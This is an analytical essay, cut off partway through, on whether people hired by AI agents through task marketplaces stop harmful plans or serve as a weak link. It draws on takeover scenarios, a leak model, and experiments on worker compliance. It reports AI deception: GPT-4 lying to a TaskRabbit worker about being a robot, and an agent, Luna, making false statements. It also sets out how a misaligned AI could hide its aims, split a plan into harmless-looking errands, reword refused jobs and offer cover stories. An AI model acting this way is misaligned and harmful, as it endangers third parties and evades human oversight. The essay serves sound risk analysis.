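# Do Hired Human Workers Act as a Safety Check on AI Action in the Physical World, or as a Weak Link?

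## How an AI system hires people, and what a worker would have to do to stop it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. It has no hands, so when a goal requires a physical task, such as collecting a parcel or photographing a shopfront, the agent can pay a person to do it. People already take such jobs. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*, drawing on reporting by WIRED, lists requests to count pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and to deliver CBD gummies for $75. A "hired intermediary" is anyone paid to carry out a task in the physical world for an AI system or for someone using one.

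AI safety researchers worry about AI systems hiring people because it removes the need for robots. Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an agent that hires a person gains all of that person's abilities, including driving cars, moving objects, seeing and smelling. Relying on people can also be reassuring, because if every physical act has to pass through a person, that person has a chance to notice that something is wrong and decline. How useful that chance is depends on how the hiring works and what the worker would have to do.

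### From job post to payment

Hiring works in much the same way on any website. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 for AI agents to hire people, includes a post office errand among the examples in its developer documentation. The agent posts a title, a description, an estimate of one hour and a fixed price of $35. It reads the applications, accepts one, and can message the applicant about the details. The worker does the job and sends back proof, typically a photograph with a time stamp or location data (Becher, 2026, *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'*). The agent checks the proof against the task and approves it, and the worker gets the money.

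The description in that example gives the worker the post office's address, the parcel number and an instruction to bring valid ID, but leaves out what the parcel contains, who wants it and why. This is normal for an errand, and no stage of the process requires a client to give a reason.

Most marketplaces of this kind use escrow: the site takes the client's money before the work starts and holds it until the client approves the result. On RentAHuman a client who books a particular person and then goes silent does not keep the money. In the documentation's example the site releases it to the worker two days after the deadline, unless the client opens a dispute, which freezes the payment until an administrator has reviewed it. (Large "enterprise" accounts pay afterwards instead.)

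Escrow lets strangers deal with each other, so a worker who expects the site to guarantee the pay has less reason to ask who the client is. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, list this reduced need for trust as one advantage such a marketplace offers an abuser over an underground forum. Escrow also gives a worker who becomes uneasy halfway through a job a reason to continue, because they have already put in the time and would probably lose the pay by stopping.

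### Three routes to a worker

The oldest way for an AI system to hire people is through the ordinary labour market, using job boards, business directories and phone calls. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that lets AI agents run real businesses, gave an agent named Luna a shop to open. Luna listed jobs on Indeed, interviewed about 20 candidates by phone and made offers to a handful, while the founders told Good Morning America that they only observed. Luna also found painters on Yelp and sent them an inquiry, according to a company blog post quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. People still have some oversight when an agent hires this way. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs is the legal employer of the shop's staff, and according to Moneywise, its operations team still approves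 significant purchases. Shop staff also see the same business every day, so they have time to notice things that a worker on a one-hour errand would miss.

General task marketplaces such as TaskRabbit, Fiverr and Upwork offer a faster route. They are built for human clients, so an agent has to fill in forms and type into a chat window as a person would. It also needs someone, usually its user, to supply a login and a payment card. *The TaskRabbit example*, by ARC Evals, describes the best-known case, which comes from the group's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 model for dangerous abilities. The model wrote a job description, picked a worker from a list, chatted with him, and left a tip and a five-star review. But a researcher operated the browser for it and gave it a hint when it got stuck.

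Marketplaces for AI agents replace the web page with a software interface, so that an agent can send a command such as "create bounty" (a bounty is a posted task) and receive a structured reply. This is called programmatic posting. Many agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI systems to outside software. RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles and invites clients to "let your AI agent make the match". One competitor, the similarly named RentHuman, supplies Russian-speaking workers, holds their pay in escrow and charges a 20% fee. The jobs can be ordinary. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, the company's profile on the website of the start-up accelerator that backs it, mentions in-store photographs, supply runs and an AI-managed laundromat.

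Posting jobs through software changes the scale of hiring more than its nature. An agent can hire up to 500 people with a single post on RentAHuman, and the site can alert the agent's software when somebody applies. According to RentAHuman's documentation, an agent can also open an account without a human operator, using only a name and an email address, though it may choose to link itself to an operator. The need for payment limits agents somewhat, since a standard account gets a link to a checkout page where somebody has to pay. An agent that already has a card number could presumably fill in that page too.

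### Who may stand behind the agent

JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that the agent usually works for a company or developer that connected it to the platform. An ordinary client wants something harmless, such as a parcel or a photograph. When a job does contribute to harm, it matters a good deal whose idea the harm was.

The harmful intent may be the user's. Krook imagines a bank robber whose AI agent hires people to rent a van, drive it to a given place and teach the robber to pick locks. Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence of human clients using RentAHuman for fraud. Such a user may first have to jailbreak the AI, which means tricking it into doing something its developers trained it to refuse. The worker is then a second check, after the AI's refusals.

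An agent can also overstep when its user is honest. In another of Krook's scenarios, a user asks for "lots of money" and is appalled to find that the agent has set up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people on Fiverr to establish the company and organise its meetings. The incident database entry *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (OECD, 2026) describes a much milder case, in which Luna made false statements about what it had done in the store and, because of system errors, tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. A worker can most easily stop an agent whose user is honest, because one phone call to that user could end the matter.

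The remaining possibility is a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Krook also calls the agent in the pyramid scheme misaligned, but the worker's situation there is different because that agent, though it oversteps, is still trying to make its user rich. A misaligned AI in the sense used here has a different goal, and if it is capable enough, it has reason to hide its plan from both its user and the people it hires. Nobody can rely on it to refuse harmful tasks, and its user may know nothing about the plan, so the worker could be the first person to see any part of it. A human check would be most valuable in this case, but direct evidence of such cases is also thinnest. Mehta and Deshkumar saw signs of agents posting jobs without their owners' knowledge, but could not rule out that a person had posted them. They also raise the possibility, which they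 did not observe, that an outsider could use prompt injection to take over an honest user's agent by hiding instructions in text the agent reads.

### The four steps of a check

To stop a harmful plan, a worker has to notice something odd, judge that it points to harm, refuse the job, and report it. People do not always take these steps in order, and any one step can fail even when the others succeed.

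A worker can notice a problem only from the job description, the messages and whatever is visible on the spot, which can reveal very little. A request to confirm a library's opening hours looks harmless, as Mehta and Deshkumar observe of a real series of posts, even if the answer serves a larger scheme. Noticing a problem doesn't stop the job by itself, because at most it leads the worker to ask a question, which the client can answer.

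It is hard for a worker to tell whether a request is suspicious, because odd requests are normal on these sites. Becher mentions a job facilitating a 30-minute panic attack. In February 2026 an agent asked for somebody to meet a man at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. Krook quotes the post to illustrate a site full of experimenters and people after "meme-worthy material". Mehta and Deshkumar coded the same post independently of each other, and both marked it as relevant to security, since an attacker would also specify a named place, an exact time and a delivery to a particular person. Researchers with time to reflect interpreted the post differently, and a worker with a minute to decide will not judge it more reliably.

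Judgement also changes the worker's legal position. In criminal law, a person who carries out the act of a crime without guilty knowledge is an innocent agent, and whoever used that person is responsible. A worker who understood the purpose loses this protection. In Krook's reading of English law, a worker who suspected it and took a "don't ask questions" approach may lose it too. Fear of prosecution gives a worker a reason to refuse, but only after the first two steps have succeeded.

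A worker who refuses a job leaves the client free to ask someone else, and on a marketplace with far more workers than jobs, the next applicant may be minutes away. When a job is posted openly, people who dislike the look of it usually scroll past, and neither the client nor the site learns why. Refusal is more effective when the task needs a rare skill, a licence or a person in a remote place, or when the client has little time left. People also turn jobs down because the pay is poor or the journey is long, which blocks harmless jobs and, by accident, harmful ones too.

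Only a report can affect anything beyond the individual job, such as the client's account, its other posts and the other people working on the same plan. A report to a platform, an employer or the police helps only if the recipient acts on it and can find the client. Finding the client may be hard, because the software that RentAHuman gives to agents lets one installation create and switch between several identities, so closing one account may not remove the client behind it. People can also report a job without having refused it. A worker who becomes uneasy after finishing the job can still call the police, and so can someone who only read the post.

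### Suspicion of the client and suspicion of the purpose

A suspicious worker may be wondering who the client is or what the job is for. Answering one question may not answer the other. A worker may know that the client is a machine but have no idea what the job is for, or may trust a longtime client and still see that the latest errand makes no sense.

In the early cases of AI hiring, workers often wondered whether they were dealing with an AI but hardly ever asked what the work was for. The TaskRabbit worker described by ARC Evals asked whether his client was a robot, accepted a false answer and carried on, without asking why the client wanted the account he was setting up. One of the two people hired by Luna, an Andon Labs agent, told reporters that he had been wary because of AI scams, according to Moneywise. Andon Labs recounts in *Towards a happy future with AI employers* that a man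 hired by another of its agents to assemble a gym noticed that the caller "sounded like a bot", but he found it funny and had no complaints. The shop and the gym were harmless, so asking about their purpose would have revealed nothing wrong.

Suspicion of the client mostly protects the worker, who wants to get paid and not be cheated. An escrow deposit or a plausible lie can remove it. A safety check needs workers to be suspicious of the job's purpose, because that protects third parties. On a marketplace designed for AI agents to hire people, a worker learns nothing about the job by discovering that the client is an AI. If rules made agents disclose that they are AIs, workers would get an answer to the question they already ask about the client, but not to the question of what the job is for.

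A client who expects a worker to be careful can get around each step the worker would have to take to stop a plan. The client can split the plan among several people, so that the one who buys a backpack and the one who buys tickets to a match each see only a lawful errand. The client can also pay well, which makes the job harder to refuse, especially for someone who needs the money. If a worker asks what the job is for, the client can make up an innocent reason.

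### What kinds of evidence exist

No single body of evidence shows how often workers complete all four steps. Experiments on paid participants can measure the acceptance rate, the share of workers asked who agree to a given job, and can test whether pay or wording changes it. However, ethics rules keep the tasks mild, and participants may assume that a researcher would not let them do real damage. Trials in which an AI system did the hiring show whether an agent can complete a hire and what workers ask before it does, but they involve only a few people and mostly harmless work.

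Unlike the trials, records from task marketplaces show what clients post, at what price, and how many people apply. They don't include private messages or what people thought when they read a post and didn't apply, and an application doesn't mean the job was completed. Criminal and espionage cases are the only source in which real clients used real workers to do serious harm. They are also the most distorted by selection effects, because only some cases come to light. A plot leaves a court file if a courier reports it to the police or if it ends in an explosion. There is no record of a plot that failed because three people in a row found the job strange and didn't reply, or of one that succeeded without anyone tracing the errands behind it.

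## The two arguments, and a simple calculation that tests them

Because the record is patchy, both sides of the debate over hired workers have mostly based their arguments on what a harmful plan would require. They agree that an AI without a body needs human help, but disagree about how many people would have to help and how much of the plan those people would understand.

### Why workers might be a weak link

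In the most extreme version of this argument, the AI needs only one worker. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) describes how an AI far more intelligent than people could act in the physical world without a body. The AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a microscopic factory that builds better machines, and the AI no longer needs human workers.

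Nobody has built such a factory, but the worker's part does not depend on the technology. Mixing samples is ordinary laboratory work, and the result presumably looks like any other cloudy liquid. Yudkowsky specifies that the worker has no idea the client is an AI. The plan also requires the worker not to wonder what the mixture is for, but a client who has to offer a bribe has probably already given them a reason to.

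The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the more general argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines an AI with "cognitive superpowers". According to the summary in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, these include manipulating people's psychology, generating wealth for itself or its human allies, and avoiding any takeover attempt that people might detect and stop. A suspicious worker would not stop such an AI if it could predict who would be suspicious and ask somebody else.

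In his 2022 *Cold Takes* post, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity without being any cleverer than people. By his estimate, the computing power that trained the first human-level AI could also run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. The copies could recruit people to rent property and servers for them, using deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. The authorities would find this property hard to spot because it would officially belong to a person. Refusals would matter little, because millions of copies could approach millions of people at once. But unlike a worker hired for an errand, someone who has accepted a promise about life after an AI takeover knows what is going on and can tell others, and even a deceived landlord has months to become curious.

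Task splitting works with much weaker AI. In one of Krook's examples, a user jailbreaks an agent to prepare a terrorist attack. The agent hires different people to buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage space, find out where a big match will be held and buy tickets for it. Each of these tasks is lawful. If the agent hires further agents, which hire workers in turn, the plan spreads across separate branches, much like the cells of a terrorist organisation.

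An attorney writing for JURIST describes a plan to learn a person's daily routine that comes closer to having no suspicious part. One worker confirms what time the person leaves a building, another photographs an address the person visits in the afternoon, and another notes which car is parked outside a house at night. A careful worker might hesitate to time a stranger's departures, but no worker has to follow anyone, and only the agent and whoever instructed it see the combined information. The attorney adds that software can produce hundreds of such errands in the time it takes to write an email.

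The client in these accounts can keep asking until somebody agrees, and it also decides what each worker gets to see.

### Why workers might be a check

The client cannot control what people do after reading the job post, and most of them are strangers who owe it nothing. Its plan works only if every job gets done, and a single report to the police might end it.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, led a 2025 study of whether AI could kill every human through nuclear war, engineered diseases or climate change. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer writes that an AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep going after society collapsed. The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it did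 all four.

The climate scenario shows how much help that could mean. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, so the AI would have to arrange production of a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases while evading international monitoring. One-hour errands seem unlikely to be enough for that. It would take factories, suppliers, and employees who come in every day and can see what the plant is making.

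Vermeer's argument shows that human help is necessary for extinction, but not that people would withhold it. He also considers it plausible that somebody could build an AI with all four abilities. Robbing a bank or killing one person would take far fewer helpers than causing extinction. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to the study, adds that an AI which had already escaped human control would be in no hurry. Such an AI could keep looking for helpers after a great many refusals.

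### How fast secrets leak

The belief that big plots give themselves away is old. Machiavelli thought it almost miraculous for many people to keep a secret for long, in a passage that Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, quotes. Five years earlier, Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, had tried to calculate how long a secret lasts. The model supposes that everyone who knows it has the same small chance, p, of giving it away in a given year, whether by accident or on purpose, and that one leak is enough to expose it. If N people know, the chance that the secret is out after t years is

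L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

Grimes estimated p from three scandals: the mass surveillance of internet users by the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden exposed; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and unsound forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each scandal broke. The lowest estimate, from the NSA case, is about four leaks per million people per year. At that rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5% risk of exposure, but only 125 could keep one for a century. The FBI case gives a rate 60 times higher, which would cut the five-year limit to about 42 people.

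Grimes was arguing against claims such as a faked Moon landing, which would have required thousands of people to lie. The same formula gives a much lower chance that hired workers would expose a plan. If 21 people know about a plan that lasts a month, the chance of a leak is about 1 in 2,300, even at the FBI rate. Grimes suspects that lasting conspiracies stay secret mainly because few people know about them.

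Unwitting workers don't count towards N, because the model includes only people who know about the deception. If a misaligned AI acted entirely through unwitting workers, N would be zero, and so would the predicted chance of a leak. But the estimate of p is based on employees of secretive institutions, whom Grimes assumes to be mostly dedicated to concealment. Someone who saw an odd job post has no such loyalty and would probably talk much more readily.

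Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math*, one of several criticisms of the paper, relays the complaint that a basic error at the start throws off the whole model. *Correction* (Grimes, March 2016) replaced the equations for groups whose size changes over time, because the original curves for shrinking groups let the chance that exposure had already happened go down, which is impossible. The main results assumed a constant group size, so the correction did not affect them.

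Hagen's *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) raises objections that matter more for hired workers. Grimes used only exposed conspiracies, and nobody knows how many others never came to light. He also counted whole institutions as conspirators, although most NSA employees may not have known about the surveillance programme. Hagen quotes the philosopher M R. X. Dentith, who observes that a person can take part in a conspiracy without realising it. The philosopher David Coady notes that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their purpose, and for an errand that could be the same afternoon.

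Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is enough. In 2006, seven years before Snowden, an AT&T technician named Mark Klein alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and little came of it. A group that included a Public Health Service employee sent an editorial about the Tuskegee study to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and nothing happened. Hagen thinks Snowden succeeded because he had proof. A worker who reports a strange errand usually has little evidence beyond a screenshot.

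One of Dentith's points supports the human check more. The people who exposed the three scandals Grimes studied had not taken part in them, but worked in the same institutions, found out what was going on and objected. People outside a plan can therefore stop it if they get close enough to see something wrong, and a client that posts a job shows a small part of its plan to everyone who reads the post.

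### The chance of hiring someone before anyone reports

To find out how much those readers matter, it makes sense to count the people a client asks rather than the people who know its secret. The numbers in the following calculation are invented for illustration, although experiments have measured refusal rates for some kinds of task.

Suppose the client asks workers one at a time. A share a of them accept, which is the acceptance rate. Of those who refuse, a share s report the job, and for now any report ends the plan. Each worker then does one of three things:

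- accepts, with probability a;
- refuses and reports, with probability (1 − a)s;
- refuses and says nothing, with probability (1 − a)(1 − s).

After a silent refusal the client is back where it started and asks the next person. Silent refusals therefore drop out of the calculation, and the only question is whether an acceptance or a report comes first. The chance that the client hires someone before any report is

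a / (a + (1 − a)s)

Suppose most people find a job suspicious, so that only 10% accept it, and 5% of those who refuse report it. Of every 1,000 people asked, 100 would accept, 45 would refuse and report, and 855 would refuse and say nothing. If the client keeps asking until someone accepts or reports, the chance that someone accepts first is 100 out of 145, or 0.69, so the client would probably get the job done even though 90% of workers would refuse it.

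If nobody reports the job, a client that can keep asking has a success chance of 1, however few people accept. Refusals only delay the client, which has to ask ten people on average at a 10% acceptance rate instead of one or two at 90%. Even occasional reporting would change this. At the 10% acceptance rate, the client's chance would fall to one half if one refuser in nine reported the job.

A plan that needs several jobs risks being reported each time. If a suspicious job has a 0.69 chance of finding a worker before anyone reports it, the chance that five such jobs all do so is only 0.16. On these numbers the argument for the human check looks strong, provided that the client cannot make the jobs look less suspicious.

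### What splitting does to the odds

The weak-link argument says it can. If the client breaks its plain into errands so ordinary that 90% of workers accept, and the reporting rate stays at 5%, the chance that each job succeeds rises to 0.994. The chance that twenty such jobs all succeed is then about 0.90.

| Plan | Acceptance rate | Chance per job | Chance that every job finds a worker before any report |
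|---|---|---|---|
| One suspicious job | 10% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Five suspicious jobs | 10% | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Twenty harmless-looking jobs | 90% | 0.994 | 0.90 |
| Twenty harmless-looking jobs and one suspicious job | 90% and 10% | 0.994 and 0.69 | 0.62 |

Splitting the work brings in more people who might report it, but makes each of them less suspicious. In this example the drop in suspicion matters far more, since it would take about 67 harmless-looking jobs to add as much risk of a report as one suspicious job. The number of people involved, which the argument about leaks relies on, is therefore a poor guide to how likely a plan is to be reported.

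The last row of the table is closer to most real plans, because splitting a plan into harmless-looking jobs usually leaves at least one that still looks suspicious. Krook's errands for the terrorist attack go only as far as the tickets. Somebody still has to build a bomb and take it to the match, and no job description can make that look like an ordinary errand. One such job lowers the client's chance of success from 0.90 to 0.62. In practice, the suspicious job probably accounts for even more of the risk to the plan, since people mostly refuse ordinary errands over pay or distance and have nothing to report. If only 0.5% of those who refuse the harmless-looking jobs report them, the chance that all twenty succeed is 0.99, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from the suspicious job.

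Whether any step stays suspicious depends on the kind of harm and on who is behind the plan. The surveillance that JURIST describes may have no such step, because the agent puts the pieces together itself, out of everyone's sight. Yudkowsky's scenario avoids one by giving the dangerous work to machines that do not yet exist. A human criminal can do the suspicious part in person, as Krook's bank robber does after hiring people to rent and drive the van. A misaligned AI without a body or a willing accomplice has to find a worker for that part too, or find a plan without a suspicious step.

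### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that workers decide independently, that they do not warn each other, and that the client learns nothing from a refusal. It also assumes that the client can ask as many people as it likes and that every report works. Changing these assumptions one at a time can raise or lower the result a lot. The starting point below is the single suspicious job, with a chance of 0.69.

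| Change | Client's chance |
|---|---|
| Only one report in five leads anyone to act | 0.92 |
| After one refusal the client rewords the job, and 90% of workers now accept | 0.95 |
| One refuser in five reports, instead of one in twenty | 0.36 |
| Only three suitable workers exist | 0.26 |
| Workers warn each other, and every refusal halves the next worker's willingness | 0.18 |

Clients that learn are a serious problem for the human check, because they can learn from a refusal which part of a job looked odd. Most human criminals would learn something from a refusal too, and a language model can rewrite a job post in seconds. Reports that nobody acts on help the client almost as much as refusals do, and Hagen's examples suggest that such reports are common.

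Shared warnings have the opposite effect. Without them a silent refusal achieves nothing, but if workers talk on a forum, or a platform notices that everyone is turning down the same post, each refusal makes the next hire harder. Refusals also have some effect when suitable workers are scarce. With only three, the client's chance of success would be 0.27 even if nobody reported anything, so nearly all of the protection comes from refusals.

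It is harder to judge whether the jobs are independent. Workers who read the same cover story tend to believe it or doubt it together. Suppose half of all plans have a good story, with which the client succeeds at each job with probability 0.994, and half have a bad one, with which the probability is 0.385. The average per job is still 0.69, but the probability that five jobs in a row succeed rises from 0.16 to about 0.49. Multiplying the probabilities as if the jobs were independent therefore overstates how much safety comes from needing many workers.

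The formula also leaves out people who accept a job and report it later. This matters most for harmless-looking jobs, because nearly everyone accepts those. If one in a hundred of these workers suspected the truth and reported it in time, the chance for the twenty errands would drop from 0.90 to about 0.73. They could do this only if something revealed the job's purpose before the harm was done, such as a strange instruction on arrival or a news story about a similar plot. In known cases of deception, many of the people involved found out only when the police arrived or the bomb went off.

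### What the law encourages workers to do

Both the acceptance rate and the reporting rate depend partly on what workers expect to happen to them. Krook illustrates the rule on innocent agents with the old English case of Saunders and Archer. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child without knowing it was poisoned. The child died, and the court convicted Saunders of murder but not his wife. A mistaken belief can also protect people. In Cogan and Leak (1976), a husband led a drunken friend to believe that his wife consented to sex when she did not, and criminal responsibility fell on the husband, not the friend.

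A person who helps with somebody else's crime is in a similar position. Lord Goddard held in Johnson v Youden (1950) that a helper must at least know "the essential matters" that make up the offence. The worker who buys a backpack for a stranger does not know them. That seems fair, but it also means a worker who never gets suspicious does not risk conviction as a helper, and so has no legal reason to look more closely.

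The rule of wilful blindness, which may apply to Krook's "don't ask questions" workers, closes part of this gap. Courts can treat someone who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids finding out as if they knew, so a suspicious worker has a reason to ask. But a believable lie in reply helps the client by calming the worker's suspicion and by giving the worker a defence, since an honest mistake is not wilful blindness.

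Neither rule gives workers an incentive to report. A worker who refuses is already safe from prosecution, and English law imposes no general duty to tell the police about other people's crimes, though terrorism is an exception. In the calculation, the threat of prosecution can lower the acceptance rate but does little to raise the reporting rate, and refusals without reports mostly just delay the client.

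When an innocent worker was following an AI's instructions, there may be nobody to convict. Krook works through five scenarios with four parties in each: the user, the AI agent, its developer and the worker. Only one of the twenty outcomes is clear liability, for a user who deliberately sets out to commit a crime. In nine, the party is not liable, and in the other ten, liability depends on what the party knew, intended or neglected. The worker's liability depends on what they knew in all five scenarios.

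To fill this gap, Krook proposes strict liability for users and workers where the risk is common knowledge. Under strict liability, a person is responsible for an offence even if they neither intended it nor were careless. In the detailed discussion of workers, however, Krook describes a milder duty to take reasonable care, which a worker would breach by, for example, accepting a huge transfer of money from an AI agent without checking. A careful worker who was fooled anyway would have met this duty but could still be guilty under strict liability.

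The obvious objection to strict liability is that it punishes people for being deceived. If it weren't limited to commonly known risks, the woman who passed on the apple would have been convicted. But the limit helps only if somebody can say which risks are commonly known, and that is hard for a task like collecting a parcel, where the risk depends on the parcel. Prosecutors might also be tempted to stretch the limit. Krook notes that when the user has hidden behind false accounts, the worker may be the only person the police can identify, which gives them a strong incentive to find a way to hold the worker responsible.

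The rule may not stop many plans, either. Suppose fear of prosecution cut the acceptance rate for harmless-looking errands from 90% to 50%. If the newly cautious workers reported as often as other refusers, the chance of filling all twenty jobs would fall from 0.90 to 0.38. But someone who turns down a parcel job out of general legal caution has nothing in particular to report. If the extra refusers reported nothing, the chance would fall only to 0.82, and honest clients would lose just as many workers as criminals.

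Strict liability could also discourage workers who find out too late from going to the police. Somebody who delivered a package on Monday and reads on Tuesday what was in it may be the best witness, and possibly the only person able to lead the police to the other workers. Under strict liability, that person would be confessing to a crime by calling them. A legal defence for workers who report promptly would remove that fear and could make calling the police their safest choice.

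## Experiments on whether paid people refuse harmful or suspicious work

The calculation above used invented acceptance rates, but psychologists and computer scientists have been measuring real ones since the 1960s. They ask people to do something they have good reason to refuse, and count how many do it. Few of these experiments gave participants anyone to report to, so there is hardly any data on how often people report such requests.

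### Openly dishonest instructions

Refusal is easiest to study when the request is obviously wrong. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and AI models responded to the same dishonest instructions. In the study, 390 people in the United States wrote short instructions for an agent who would report ten die rolls for them. The writers earned 1 cent for a reported one, 2 cents for a two and so on, so an instruction to report a six every time was a request to cheat. Another 975 people each carried out four sets of these instructions. They could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the writer wanted, so honesty cost them money.

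These human agents obeyed about 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. Four AI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) obeyed about 95%. In a second experiment, 869 people reported somebody else's earnings, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross as a "tax". People obeyed about a quarter of the requests to declare nothing, and the models obeyed about 60%. So if a user persuades an AI agent to act dishonestly, the person it hires may still refuse. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap may be different with today's models.

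Much of the human refusal was partial. When the client wanted them to declare nothing, people declared none of the money 26% of the time, part of it 39% of the time, and all of it 35% of the time. The AI agents also declared all of it 35% of the time, so people differed from them mainly in cheating by less than the client wanted. Some jobs, such as handing over a parcel, can't be partly done, and it is unclear whether the people who compromised would accept or refuse them. For such jobs, these figures are consistent with an acceptance rate anywhere from 26% to 65%.

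Köbis and colleagues measured refusal, the third step of the check, almost on its own, because participants could see from the instruction itself what was wrong with it. They could not decline the job or report whoever wrote the instruction, so they could refuse only by giving an honest figure. Even at acceptance rates of 25% to 40%, a client that can keep asking needs to ask only 2.5 to 4 people on average before one agrees.

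### What higher pay does

Those experiments offered everyone the same bonus for cheating, whereas *It's All About The Benjamins* (Christin, Egelman and colleagues, 2011) varied the pay. The researchers offered workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, money to download an unknown program and run it for an hour. The job description mentioned a "CMU Distributed Computing Project", which did not exist, and didn't say what the program did. The program ran a timer and collected harmless statistics, but the workers had no way of knowing that. The researchers reposted the job at a higher price each week for five weeks, and nobody could be paid twice.

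| Payment | People who viewed the job | People who ran the program | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 291 | 64 | 22% |
| $0.05 | 272 | 60 | 22% |
| $0.10 | 363 | 73 | 20% |
| $0.50 | 823 | 294 | 36% |
| $1.00 | 1,105 | 474 | 43% |

Pay made no difference until it reached 50 cents. From that point, many more people viewed the job, and a larger share of those viewers accepted it. Offering a dollar therefore put the program on more than seven times as many computers as offering a cent did.

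In a survey of 513 people who ran the program, around 70% understood that running unknown programs from the site was dangerous. Those paid 50 cents or a dollar rated the danger higher than those paid less (2.9 against 2.4 on a five-point scale). The higher pay had evidently attracted more cautious people, who would have been the most likely to stay away if the pay were lower. Half of the downloads also triggered a Windows warning on newer computers, asking whether to give the program administrator access, but the warning had no measurable effect.

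Workers discussed the job with each other, but this helped the client, whereas in the earlier calculation workers who warned each other sharply cut the client's chance of success. Users of two worker forums rated the job as legitimate because the client paid on time and their anti-virus software had not flagged the program. Neither fact had any bearing on whether the program was safe. One user wrongly thought it was scanning his computer for open connections, and was happy to take the money anyway. A forum can spread reassurance as easily as suspicion, and a client who pays promptly will have a good reputation on it.

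Workers here noticed the risk and judged it correctly, but went ahead anyway. However, the risk was mostly to their own computers, and people who would risk their own laptop may still refuse to endanger a stranger. Criminals do use hijacked computers to attack other people, but few workers would have had that in mind. The 57% who viewed the one-dollar job but did not run the program did not all refuse it. Some had no Windows computer, which the job required, and others presumably preferred to do something else.

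### One job in a harmless and a suspicious version

Task splitting depends on each job looking harmless. Harris (2011), in *Dirty Deeds Done Dirt Cheap*, was early to point out that clients could use online workers for unethical ends that the workers might not know about. Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar, in *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems*, came closest to testing how much a job's appearance matters, with 1,140 Mechanical Turk workers in 2014.

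They posted two jobs under different client names, each paying 5 cents. The first job sent workers to the second, which was to transcribe the text in an image. In the versions that tested theft, workers then had to report what the image contained to the first client, who was in effect paying them to copy another client's data.

Some workers saw a computer-generated picture of a credit card with an obviously fake number and the name "Card Holder", and 62.1% of them handed over the text. Others saw a photograph of what looked like a real card, and 32.8% of them handed over the details, about half the rate for the fake card. In a version where workers only had to click a "done" button after the second job, 73.8% completed it. The difference between that rate and the rate for the fake card was small enough to be chance.

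Both versions of the job were equally odd, since no honest client needs strangers to fetch text from a competitor's job. Workers mostly ignored this and reacted to the photograph. This supports the weak-link argument, because a client who splits up a plan can usually keep anything as revealing as the photograph out of the job description. It also slightly supports the view that workers act as a safety check, because many evidently looked closely even though 5 cents gave them little reason to.

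In a related test, the first client told workers what answer to give in the second job. When the client told them to type "sun" for a scrawl that could have been "fun" or "sun", 75% completed the job. Significantly fewer did when the instruction was the same but the image clearly read "length". Only 28% of those who saw "length" typed "sun", and the rest quietly gave the right answer. People seem more willing to follow an instruction that might be correct than one they can see is false, which again favours a client who gives vague instructions.

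In *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously*, Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2015) found that roughly a third of workers would pass on potentially sensitive information. Higher pay doubled that to two thirds, about the same rate as for the obviously fake card at 5 cents. A client who cannot disguise a job may therefore be able to get the same result by paying more, but the workers would have more idea of what they were doing and be more dangerous witnesses later.

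Companies may also split up jobs to protect privacy, cutting documents into pieces so that no online worker sees a whole medical record. Lasecki and colleagues point out that a date of birth, a sex and a postcode each reveal very little, but together they identify 87% of people in the United States. Because careful, honest clients also send out fragments without context, a worker cannot treat the lack of context as a warning.

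These experiments give a little evidence on the fourth step, reporting. Some workers contacted the researchers about the suspicious job, though Lasecki and colleagues do not say how many. In an informal survey of Mechanical Turk workers in HuffPost's *Amazon Mechanical Jerk*, those who looked into their clients to see what they were contributing to were no more likely than others to report unethical jobs to Amazon. One respondent had once or twice taken jobs that amounted to selling votes, and thought it was wrong. If that is typical, judging a job correctly does not lead people to report it, or even to refuse it.

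### Orders from a distance

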